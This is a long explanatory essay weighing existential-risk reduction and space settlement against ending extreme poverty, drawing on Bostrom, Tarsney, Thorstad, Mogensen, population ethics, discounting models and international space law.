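That result depends on what causes the danger. If people run the risk while inventing something and are safe once they have it, hurrying can be harmless or harmful. Charles Jones has compared such inventions to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the number of shots and the only way to lower the total risk is to stop playing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models of this kind, faster growth can raise or lower the risk, depending on details that nobody can measure.

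A bigger doubt is whether real governments would act like the planner in the model, who spends on safety whenever that is worth the cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. They give an example with fixed safety policies in which speeding up technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. In a discussion of the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of rivals can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology at any level of wealth. The United States was the richest country in the world when it built more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

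Greaves and Tarsney call the 2020 draft's argument inconclusive because it considers only one factor. In their counterexample, the danger from the first very powerful AI system might depend on the values of the governments and companies that dominate the world when it arrives. If those values improve over time, faster growth would increase the danger by bringing the system before they have improved as much. AI companies have since begun handing over part of their own research to their models, so the dangerous period may arrive much sooner than a model with steady 2% growth allows for.

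Greaves and Tarsney are also unconvinced by the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that growth itself benefits the far future because each later generation would be better off. Beyond a certain income, more money seems to do little for people's well-being, and Earth can support only so many people. Faster growth would then mostly bring humanity to its ceiling sooner. They make a partial exception for space settlement, since people who start earlier can reach more galaxies and so have a higher ceiling. By Ord's figures, though, each year saved raises the ceiling by only one part in 5 billion.

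### Poverty and the odds of survival

Even if the growth model were right, it would have little bearing on ending extreme poverty. Raising every extremely poor person to $3.00 a day would add no more to world output than about three months of growth at 2% a year. Nearly all the dangerous research is done in richer countries, and most decisions about how to control it are made there, so the income of a farmer in Malawi has almost no influence on either.

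Better health care in poor countries might also lower the risk of human extinction. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied what it would take to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum that international rules require. More than half of all countries fell short at the time. Better systems would let doctors detect a new disease quickly wherever it began. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before a laboratory identified it in March 2014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that, on most estimates of the risk, the improvements would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, even counting only the lower chance of extinction. Greaves and Tarsney, who discuss the study, find the argument convincing.

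The expected lives in that comparison include a vast number of future people, so the comparison depends on the total view or something close to it. It also depends on how likely an extinction-level pandemic is, and estimates differ by a factor of 300. But under the break-even rule, even a tiny reduction in that risk would make up for the delay. Suppose that better health systems reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by a thousandth of its present size. On Ord's figure of 3%, the chance of survival would rise by 3 in 100,000, about 1,000 times the loss from a thirty-year delay. On the superforecasters' figure of 0.01%, the gain would still be about three times the loss.

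Greaves and Tarsney suggest that schooling might help too, because better-educated voters would support better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and some of the extra scientists and officials would work on reducing risks. They warn that one more donor may not achieve much because these goals are already popular, though they think many health systems in poor countries are badly short of money.

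Some poverty work would do little for human survival. Cash payments help the families who receive them but would probably not stop a pandemic. Ending poverty could also increase risk, since more people and more laboratories would eventually be able to make a dangerous germ. Nobody seems to have estimated the overall effect on risk. Laboratories and clinics have a good claim to count as safety measures, but not every anti-poverty programme does.

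### Safety before either

Bostrom concluded from his arithmetic that, for utilitarians who hold the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". On his account, expansion can wait because safety protects the chance of ever expanding, and ending poverty matters mainly when it makes humanity safer. Greaves and Tarsney remark that he gives only a minimal argument for ranking the chance of expansion above its speed. The arithmetic is sound whenever the future could be very long, but it depends on people knowing how to improve the odds.

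That assumption is easier to accept for some risks than for others. Money can buy stockpiles of protective equipment and laboratories that detect new diseases. It is less clear how money would help with an arms race between governments or AI companies, where nobody wants to slow down alone. If nobody can reliably change the odds, the rule gives no reason to prefer safety work to feeding people.

Existential risk will never reach zero, so a government that took Bostrom's maxim literally and gave safety strict priority would never reach either poverty or space. A promise to leave Earth only after solving every problem here has the same defect. A rule that sends each additional dollar where it would do the most good avoids this. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case for longtermism supports spending more on safety now, but leaves open whether the next dollar would still be as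 valuable once the world was spending, say, 2% of its output on safety, or more than $2 trillion a year.

Actual spending is far below that. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it omits regulations and programmes that reduce such risks while serving other purposes. Even a hundred times Ord's estimate would be $10 billion, less than a tenth of what governments spend on space and about a seventeenth of foreign aid in 2025. The world could multiply its spending on reducing existential risk several times without closing a space agency or a feeding programme.

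Many people also reject the idea that a poor child's claim to food depends on whether feeding her makes extinction less likely. On Shue's account of rights, she has that claim either way. Someone who accepts this and still worries about extinction has reason to begin with the clinics and laboratories that would detect the next epidemic first, because they address both concerns.

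## How much should possible future people count against people who are poor now?

The ten trillion lives that Bostrom says are lost with each second of delay are those of people who may never exist, while the 811 million people in extreme poverty are alive now. Whether to weigh both groups on the same scale is a question for population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be.

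In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. At today's population, about 83 million people would survive the first war. The second would cause only about 1% more deaths, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for as long as Earth stays habitable.

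### Creating people and helping people

Suppose that in 2200 a million people live happily on Mars who would otherwise never have existed. On the total view, this is a gain roughly as large as saving a million newborn babies who go on to live equally well. On the person-affecting view, it is no gain in itself, because without the settlement those people would not have existed to miss out on anything.

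On the total view, a large enough population can make up for almost any drop in how well people live. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 90 units each have a total of 900 billion. A trillion people, the number Bezos hopes for, would have a higher total even if each life were worth only 1 unit, barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

The total view also has trouble with child deaths. Parents who lose a child often have another, and on this view the second child's life makes up for much of what the first one lost. Most people think the first child's death is just as bad whether or not the parents have another.

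The person-affecting view also has a problem with people who are not yet born. Bostrom points out that almost anything we do changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different policies lead to different people being born. Hardly anyone alive in 2200 will be worse off because of our choices, since with other choices they would not have existed. On a strict version of the view, a government that founds a badly planned colony harms none of the children later born there, as long as their lives are worth living.

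The same problem applies to ending poverty. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if ending extreme poverty takes thirty years, some four billion people will be born before it ends. Many of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, and a large programme would change which people are born. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives less support to ending poverty than it seems to. Most people who put the poor first need a looser version, on which it is bad if whoever is born in Malawi in 2050 goes hungry, even though her parents might have had a different child.

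### Forty years each

In 2003, Bostrom considered how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from expansion into space, he wrote, sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He put this "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone with this view should treat existential risk as very important but not overriding, and would have no easy answer about where to put her effort.

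A rough calculation supports him. Extinction now would take about 330 billion years of life from the 8.3 billion people alive. The 4.9 million children who died before age five in 2024 lost about 290 million years, if each would otherwise have lived another 60. Extinction would therefore equal about 1,100 years of child deaths. But because child deaths happen every year and extinction probably won't happen, the comparison should use expected losses per year. On Ord's figure of 1 in 6 per century, the expected loss from extinction is about 550 million years of life a year, nearly twice the loss from child deaths. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI imply about 20 million, a fifteenth of the loss from child deaths.

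If only people alive now count, the money should go to clinics or to preventing catastrophes on Earth rather than to a space settlement. A settlement that became self-sustaining around 2140 would protect almost nobody who is alive today.

Bostrom thought that some people alive today might live to enjoy the wealth of a civilisation spread across the galaxies, if medical advances stop ageing. Because people forecast technology so badly, he thought it unjustified to put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of 10,000 extra years would be worth 100 years in expectation, more than the 40 years that extinction would take away.

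If he is right, people with a person-affecting view have a reason to hurry that people with the total view lack. On the total view, it hardly matters whether settlers leave in 2100 or 2200, but everyone now alive will be dead by 2200 unless medicine improves quickly. Someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that rushed technology kills everyone.

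Life extension adds much less to the case for expanding into space, though, because people could take the medicine on Earth. Bostrom's assumption about life extension also makes saving a poor child much more valuable, since a five-year-old is more likely than her grandparents to live until the breakthrough. Bostrom conceded that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money, but he hoped that advanced technology would provide new ways to turn resources into well-being.

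### Does a life count for less because it comes later?

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, a practice called discounting. With a discount rate i, something that happens in t years has the weight

1 ÷ (1 + i)^t

At 1% a year, a life 500 years away counts for 1 ÷ 1.01^500, or about 0.7% of a present one.

| Discount rate | 100 years away | 500 years away | 1,000 years away |
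|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 3% | 5% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 7 trillion |

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard way to judge public projects, and its results depend on ethical choices that are easy to miss. Baum (2009), in *Cost-benefit analysis of space exploration*, examined how these choices affect decisions about space. An analyst has to decide how to value things that nobody buys or sells, such as knowledge of our place in the universe, and who has standing, meaning whose costs and benefits count. Baum discusses whether future humans should have standing, and even extraterrestrials, whose interests might be so great that the analysis would recommend sacrificing ourselves to them.

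It makes sense to discount future money if people in 2126 will be richer than we are, because an extra dollar will do less for them, just as it does less for someone on $50,000 a year than for someone on $3.00 a day. It also makes sense to discount benefits that may never arrive. Neither reason shows that a future person's suffering matters less in itself, which is a further assumption that economists call pure time preference.

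Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, rejects pure time preference, which counts people's wellbeing for less just because they live later, on the grounds that when and where anyone is born is an arbitrary coincidence. He might carry his neighbour's groceries but not those of a stranger in another city, but only because he can help the neighbour more easily. Pure time preference also has consequences that are hard to accept. Someone in 1526 who discounted at 1% a year would have counted one death in her own time as equal to about 145 deaths today. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, quotes the philosopher John Broome as saying that most philosophers oppose pure discounting and that most economists would probably agree with them, and cites evidence that the general public does not favour it.

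The best argument for discounting the welfare of future people is that counting it fully would demand too much of each generation. If every later year counts fully and there may be a million of them, each generation should apparently live in near-poverty so that its savings can benefit later ones. Some people also think that we owe more to those close to us in time, as parents owe more to their own children. That is plausible for our children and grandchildren. But a steady discount rate of 1% a year implies that we owe people 600 years from now only about a third of what we owe people 500 years from now, which is much less plausible.

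Baum argues that the choice of discount rate may matter less than it seems, because preventing human extinction is so valuable that it would justify a lot of effort under many views on discounting. For example, at 1% a year, all future years together are worth about 100 present ones. If the population stayed at 8.3 billion, extinction would therefore mean losing the equivalent of about 830 billion present years of life, more than twice the loss to people alive now.

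But a discount rate of 1% a year removes most of the case for reaching other stars. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines settlers who set out a thousand years from now, spread at a tenth of the speed of light and leave an average of 300 million people at each star. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun. Discounted at 1%, all the life these settlers would ever add comes to about 150 million years, which is what the world now loses to child deaths in six months. Someone who uses this rate can still worry about extinction, but has little reason to care whether people ever leave the solar system.

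### A million dollars for health or for survival

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reject pure time preference and defend a stronger view than ordinary longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long run, both for judging which options are best and for deciding what people ought to do. In a wide class of decisions, they think, the best option is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. On this view, clinics and schools would deserve money mainly for their effects on the far future.

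A common objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict the far future. Tarsney tested this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million, using assumptions he deliberately made unfavourable to longtermism.

One grant, of about $1 million, pays for public health in poor countries. GiveWell's cheapest programme at the time saved a life for about $3,000, so the grant would save about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life, which makes about 10,000 healthy years. GiveWell's lowest cost per life saved is now $3,500, which hardly changes the comparison.

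The other grant pays for work to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as research on new pathogens. To estimate its effect, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it spent all its working time on nothing else. That is about 10^16 hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them. The grant therefore raises the chance of survival by

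0.01 × 20,000 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^−14

or 1 in 50 trillion.

The value of this tiny improvement depends on how long it lasts. If humanity survives the next thousand years thanks to the grant but dies out soon afterwards, the grant has achieved little. It also achieves little if, after our extinction, another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere and does as well as we would have. Tarsney groups these possibilities together as events that cancel the effect of the grant, and assumes that they occur at a constant yearly rate r. His formula is

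expected value = p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the 1 in 50 trillion. E is the yearly well-being on Earth, which he sets at 6 billion healthy years, and S is the yearly well-being at each settled star, which he sets at 300 million. The number of stars that people have reached after t years is n(t), with t counted from a thousand years from now. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no cancelling event has happened by year t. The integral adds up the results for every year until the last stars burn out, about 10^14 years from now.

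Settlers who spread in every direction at a steady speed fill a sphere, so if they travel for twice as long, they reach eight times as many stars. Growth slows once they have filled the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser outside it.

In the other model, people never leave the solar system and the population stops growing. The term for the stars disappears, and the sum runs for only 500 million years, roughly the earliest that the ageing Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, the formula becomes

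expected value ≈ p × E ÷ r

The table gives the value of the survival grant as a multiple of the health grant.

| Yearly rate r | One cancelling event about every | If people settle the stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
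| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

If people settle the stars, the survival grant wins when r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower than that but is far from sure. If the danger stayed for ever at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, the rate would be more than ten times too high for the survival grant to win. If people stay on Earth, the survival grant wins only when r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

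The first model is so sensitive to r because a tenfold drop gives people ten times as long and lets them reach about a thousand times as many stars in that time, which raises the value about ten thousandfold.

In Tarsney's model, as in Bostrom's argument about delay, whether people ever settle the stars matters far more than when they start. Delaying the settlers' departure by another 500 years only lowered the break-even rate from 0.000135 to 0.000133.

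### How much safety does a million dollars buy?

Tarsney deliberately makes his estimate of p very low. Figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's study of pandemics, which he cites, imply that $1 million would improve safety by between 3 and 40,000 times as much as he assumes. He also cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd of the career advice group 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies five million times as much safety per dollar as Tarsney assumes.

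If Todd is right, the choice depends little on whether people settle other stars. The survival grant would be better even if people never left Earth and a cancelling event happened every 17 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should also prefer it. A 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8.3 billion people, with 40 years left on average, is worth about 33,000 years of life, more than three times the 10,000 from the health grant. For such a person, the break-even price is about $330 billion per percentage point of risk reduction.

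Todd's figure is a guess that no experiment could check. Still, the gap between these estimates shows that much of the dispute is about what money can do. Two people with the same view of future generations can reach opposite conclusions because one thinks $1 million of pandemic research achieves millions of times as much as the other thinks it does.

### Long shots

Nobody knows r, the rate of cancelling events, and Tarsney argues that using a single best guess for it is a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will ever settle the stars, and, if they do, only a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events will be as rare as one in a million years. The chance of both is one in a million, but the payoff would be so large that the survival grant would still have at least 47 times the expected value of the health grant.

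He then adds a 1 in a million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers running simulated minds, as in Bostrom's higher estimate. This makes the survival grant more than 100 billion times as valuable. Nearly all of that number comes from a scenario with a 1 in a trillion probability, multiplied by the 1 in 50 trillion chance that the grant makes any difference.

Many people think expected value gives bad advice when it favors a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If a stranger promises you a trillion years of bliss for your wallet, you should probably refuse, even though you can't be certain he is lying. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value in such cases fanaticism. They call the tiny probabilities Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth betting on.

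Tarsney suggests measuring how much a choice depends on long shots by ignoring the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much must be ignored before the ranking changes. With his cautious numbers, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of about 10^−18 could make the health grant rank higher. For someone who agrees with Todd about p and thinks that interstellar settlement and a long, stable future are each more likely than not, the figure might be one in 100 million. People accept odds like that when they vote in large elections or buy safer cars for the sake of strangers.

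In earlier work he proposed a more permissive rule than maximising expected value. It often lets people decline bets on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but still requires them to take bets at moderate odds. He thinks the choice between his two grants is a borderline case, so a donor might be free to choose either, even if the survival grant has the higher expected value.

Tarsney concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for longtermism but does not defeat it, and that the case for longtermism may depend significantly on settling the stars. If r is around one in 100,000 a year, nearly all the value of the survival grant comes within the next one or two million years, so he suggests that people should perhaps be longtermists about thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

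His model also leaves out the possibility, which he raises, that an interstellar civilisation might drift between good and terrible governments, so that its average value was close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. This argument does not rule out a negative average, and anyone who expects the terrible governments to last longer would have a reason to keep people on Earth.

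### If the danger is high, the future is short

People who want to put safety first often begin with how dangerous this century is. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk makes their case weaker. His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

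Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low, if later centuries keep the original risk. Cutting it from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance that humanity survives the century. If it does, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, so the cut is worth half a century. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% adds only one point, but humanity can then expect fifty centuries if it survives this one, so that cut is also worth half a century. Reducing the risk by a trillionth of its original level would be worth a trillionth of a century. With 8.3 billion people, that is about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

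The result changes if later centuries are better than this one. If value grows with the cube of time from now on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 60 centuries like this one. Cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth would be worth 75 million. Growth therefore makes reducing risk more valuable, but much more so in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen soon, because populations are forecast to decline and interstellar expansion would take a long time to begin.

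The longtermists' best answer is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a time of perils, in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards.

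| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Safety work is extremely valuable only if the danger soon falls to almost nothing. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

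Thorstad sees only weak reasons to expect the period of danger to be short. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of those countries does, and at most twenty times the reason to act. A manyfold drop in risk would take more than that. He also thinks settling space would not end the danger quickly, since people would need thousands of years to spread far enough for distance alone to protect them.

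His argument is powerful against anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high, but weaker against someone who is unsure. Suppose she gives only a 1% chance to the best case in the table, where the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. That chance alone makes the safety work worth 1.6 present centuries, sixteen times its value if the danger never ends. One percent is not a Pascalian probability, so she can rely on it without being a fanatic. Tarsney makes a related point about his own rate, r. If people don't know how high it is, each long stretch that humanity survives is evidence that it is low.

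Thorstad's models weaken the claim that preventing extinction is so important that ending poverty hardly matters by comparison. He grants that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and his models don't weaken the case for that work.

### What does a bed net do in a thousand years?

Tarsney counted only the immediate effects of his health grant. Mogensen asks about the later effects, starting from a choice between Make-A-Wish and the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish gives treats to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. It once let a five-year-old who had finished treatment for leukaemia be Batman's sidekick for a day. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The foundation looks like the clear choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

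The long-run effects could easily be larger than that difference. Some evidence suggests that saving children's lives increases the future population, and some suggests that it reduces it by lowering birth rates. Even if everyone agreed on the direction, nobody would know whether a larger population would be better for the far future. It might produce more scientists, or more pressure on land and more wars. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, uses the same charities and thinks such effects are extremely unlikely to cancel out. Their balance will probably be much bigger than the good a net does in the short run.

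One reply is that people can ignore this uncertainty because the unknown effects could be good or bad. That works when the effects are a matter of pure chance. For example, saving a stranger's life might lead to a genocide in the year 4000 or prevent one, and *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism, argues that nobody has reason to think one more likely than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Population is harder because there are reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness.

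The orthodox answer is to put a precise probability on every possibility anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. Mogensen thinks this greatly understates our uncertainty. He suggests that a reasonable person may have a set of probability estimates, all compatible with the evidence. Under the maximality rule, which he discusses, she has to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set.

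Suppose a malaria net does 1 unit more good than a treat in the short run. On one reasonable estimate, the net does another 100 units of good in the long run, and on another it does 100 units of harm. The net is better than the treat on the first estimate and worse on the second, so the rule permits either gift. Someone who cares only about doing the most good would then have no duty to choose the net over the treat.

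Mogensen does not offer this as advice, and he admits that the maximality rule has faults, such as permitting an option that is not the best on any of the estimates. He concludes that we have no convincing theory of choice that takes the far future seriously, accounts for how uncertain we are, and still supports the usual rankings of charities.

Uncertainty about long-run effects is as much of a problem for the case for settling space as for the case for bed nets. Deudney thinks that settling space would make catastrophe more likely, while Gottlieb thinks it could make some catastrophes less likely. On this argument, someone who finds both views believable has no duty to favour or oppose settlement. Longtermists can reply that preventing extinction is different because its effect on the far future is direct and doesn't depend on guesses about birth rates. Tarsney agrees that such work has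 the best prospects, though he suspects that the case for longtermism will be harder to make with sets of probabilities than with single ones.

Shue's defence of a right to subsistence does not depend on any of these forecasts. If a child has a right to food, nobody needs to work out how she will affect the distant future before feeding her. Uncertainty about the future is a bigger problem for Singer's duty to help, because that duty applies only when helping does not mean sacrificing something of comparable importance, and the unknown losses could be large. Mogensen retells a story about a boy named Johann Kühberger, who is supposed to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, but Kühberger could not have known that, and few people would say that he ought to have let the boy drown.

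## Would expansion from an unequal world carry its inequality with it?

People who count the lives that expansion into space could add usually assume those lives would be good. Some critics doubt this, because the first settlers would come from a world where many people live in extreme poverty and a few men own rocket companies. If the settlements copied Earth's inequality, and later generations found their founding rules hard to change, it might be better to fix these problems on Earth before anyone leaves. This argument for ending poverty first doesn't depend on the cost of space travel.

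### How inequality could travel

Price would largely determine who could go to Mars. Even at Musk's target fare of $200,000, someone on the extreme poverty line would have to save her entire income for 183 years. In 2020 Musk said that people without money could take out loans and work them off in jobs on Mars. Before American independence, roughly half of the Europeans who moved to Britain's mainland colonies went on similar terms, as indentured servants who owed several years of work in return for the voyage. Some of them came to own land, but many died before their terms ended.

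A settler in debt on Mars would have little bargaining power. In 1894 the Pullman company, which built railway carriages in Chicago, cut wages by about a quarter without lowering the rent on its workers' houses. The workers went on strike and lost, but they could leave town. A settler might depend on her employer for air and water as well as housing, and the best chance to travel home would come only once every 26 months. Competing oxygen suppliers would help, but a settlement of a few hundred people could hardly support more than one.

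A settlement's founders would also choose its rules. In 2020 SpaceX asked customers of Starlink, its satellite internet service, to agree that Mars is a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. The clause probably has little legal force, because international law makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. But a company that owned the ships and the habitat would have great influence over a settlement's first constitution.

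Bad rules can harm people for centuries. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials forced Indigenous communities in parts of Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in the mines. In 2010 the economist Melissa Dell compared places on either side of the system's old boundary in Peru and found that households inside it still consumed about 25% less than those outside. Spain imposed that system on a conquered people. Nobody lives on Mars, so bad rules there would harm the settlers, their children and later arrivals.

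Early claims could last too. In *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, Haqq-Misra (2015) worries that if American companies quickly occupied most of the planet, Chinese, Indian or European settlers might find little room. Mars has about as much land as Earth, so good sites would run out long before land did. The shortage is already clear on the Moon, where the peaks near the poles that get almost constant sunlight cover only about one square kilometre. Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski pointed out in 2016 that a country could put a solar telescope on one of these peaks and ask everyone else to stay away, which would give it control without a formal claim.

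Ending extreme poverty would do little to keep inequality from spreading into space. If everyone had at least $3.00 a day, the same companies would still own the ships and few people could afford a ticket. Rules on ownership, debt and the right to leave would address the problem more directly, and governments could agree on them long before poverty ends.

### Whose lifeboat?

In 2019 the anthropologist John Traphagan asked which humanity space colonisation would save. Ćirković quotes his complaint that the assumptions behind colonisation come from "wealthy intellectual elites living in wealthy industrial societies". In *Astrotopia* (2022), the religion scholar Mary-Jane Rubenstein compares the corporate space race to a religion. She argues that its leaders promise salvation in another world, much as European empires used Christianity to justify taking land. She distrusts the phrase "for all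 mankind" and looks to Indigenous philosophies and Afrofuturism for a fairer way to live in space.

Schwartz, Traphagan and colleagues (2021) make a more practical proposal in *What Do We Need To Ask Before Settling Space?* They want settlement plans to undergo a "humanitarian review" of who would take part and who would benefit, which would continue during the journey and as the settlement grows. Governments could begin such reviews now.

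In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) answers that people should first ask whether a refuge works and only later discuss who is in it. He argues that nobody in a shipwreck would ask whom the lifeboat is for. An existential catastrophe would destroy all of humanity, so he finds it senseless to ask which humanity a settlement would save. Nobody asked which humanity the campaign to eradicate smallpox would save.

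After the Titanic sank in 1912, people did ask whom the lifeboats were for. The boats floated, but they had room for only about half of those on board. About 62% of first-class passengers survived, compared with about 25% of those in third class. Governments then agreed that ships should carry enough lifeboats for everyone, but no space settlement could have room for everyone on Earth. Ćirković is right that a fair refuge is useless if it fails. But its builders have to choose the first residents and rules to build it, so they can't leave those questions until they know that it works.

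Smallpox eradication is a poor comparison for space settlement, because it helped some of the world's poorest people first. The last outbreaks were in countries such as Bangladesh and Somalia. A settlement would mainly help the settlers and their descendants, as Schwartz and Traphagan point out. Ćirković replies that a disaster might end civilisation on Earth without killing everybody, and an advanced colony could then help the survivors. That would be a real benefit if the colony had the ships and its people wanted to send them. He also complains that critics attack the selection of settlers before anyone has proposed a procedure, but a fare of $200,000 would already select people by their ability to pay.

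### Does the law require sharing?

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. The treaty now has at least 118 parties. Secure World Foundation (2025), which studies space policy, counted 116, and Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

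Article I of the Outer Space Treaty does not require anyone to pay anyone else. A 1996 United Nations General Assembly declaration on how to apply it leaves each country free to decide how it cooperates with others. A space power could therefore argue that it does its part by sharing weather data.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is much more ambitious. Its parties regard the Moon's resources as "the common heritage of mankind". When mining is about to become feasible, they have to set up an international system that shares the benefits fairly and gives special consideration to developing countries. The agreement had only 17 parties after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and none of them launches astronauts on its own rockets.

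Far more countries have signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States agrees with each partner separately (Wikipedia, *Artemis Accords*). Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October (NASA, 2026). Signatories promise to explore peacefully, help people in trouble, share scientific data and avoid interfering with one another. They also accept that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. They may declare "safety zones" around their work, but they do not promise to share any income from mining.

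At least four countries have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space: the United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. None of these laws requires a company to share its profits with poorer countries.

| Agreement or law | Countries | What they have to share |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | At least 118 | Benefits for all countries, with no amount or method set |
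| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 | The benefits of mining, through a system that does not exist yet |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | 78 | Scientific data, without a binding duty |
| National laws on space resources | At least 4 | No profits |

A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources. The group hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026).

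Countries have shared out a scarce part of space before. Positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, are valuable because satellites there stay over the same spot on the ground. Rich countries were taking them first, so in 1976 Colombia and several other equatorial countries claimed the stretches of orbit above their territory. Colombia repeated its claim when it joined the Outer Space Treaty in 2024, and the Dutch database lists objections from ten countries, including the United States, Russia and Mexico. In 1988, governments agreed to reserve at least one position for every country in certain radio bands, but many poor countries have never used theirs because they could not afford a satellite. So governments can share access to space fairly while people are still poor, but poverty limits how much poor countries benefit from it.

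### More worlds, more wars?

Unequal shares could also lead to war. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney expects settlements to seek independence from Earth and to grow apart from it, perhaps until their people belong to different species. No common government would keep the peace between worlds or stop one from using asteroids as weapons against another.

Torres applies a similar argument to other stars in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, concluding that spreading across the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. Settlers at Epsilon Eridani, a fairly close star about 10.5 light-years away, would wait about 21 years for a reply from Earth. No court or police force could work over such distances. Neither side could be sure the other was not arming, so each might attack first out of fear. Torres takes this reasoning from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century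 philosopher who thought people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of one another. Torres also warns of "suffering risks", the danger of suffering on a far larger scale than anything in Earth's history.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) accepts that suffering risks belong in the discussion but calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed. In his later essay on sceptics, he dismisses Torres's worry about weapons that could destroy whole galaxies as bad science fiction. He points out that people already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on, and that this threat will remain as long as they stay on one planet. Distance also protects people, because an attack across ten light-years would be slow and enormously expensive, with little to gain. Deudney's fears about the solar system are harder to dismiss, because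 an asteroid could reach Earth within a few years.

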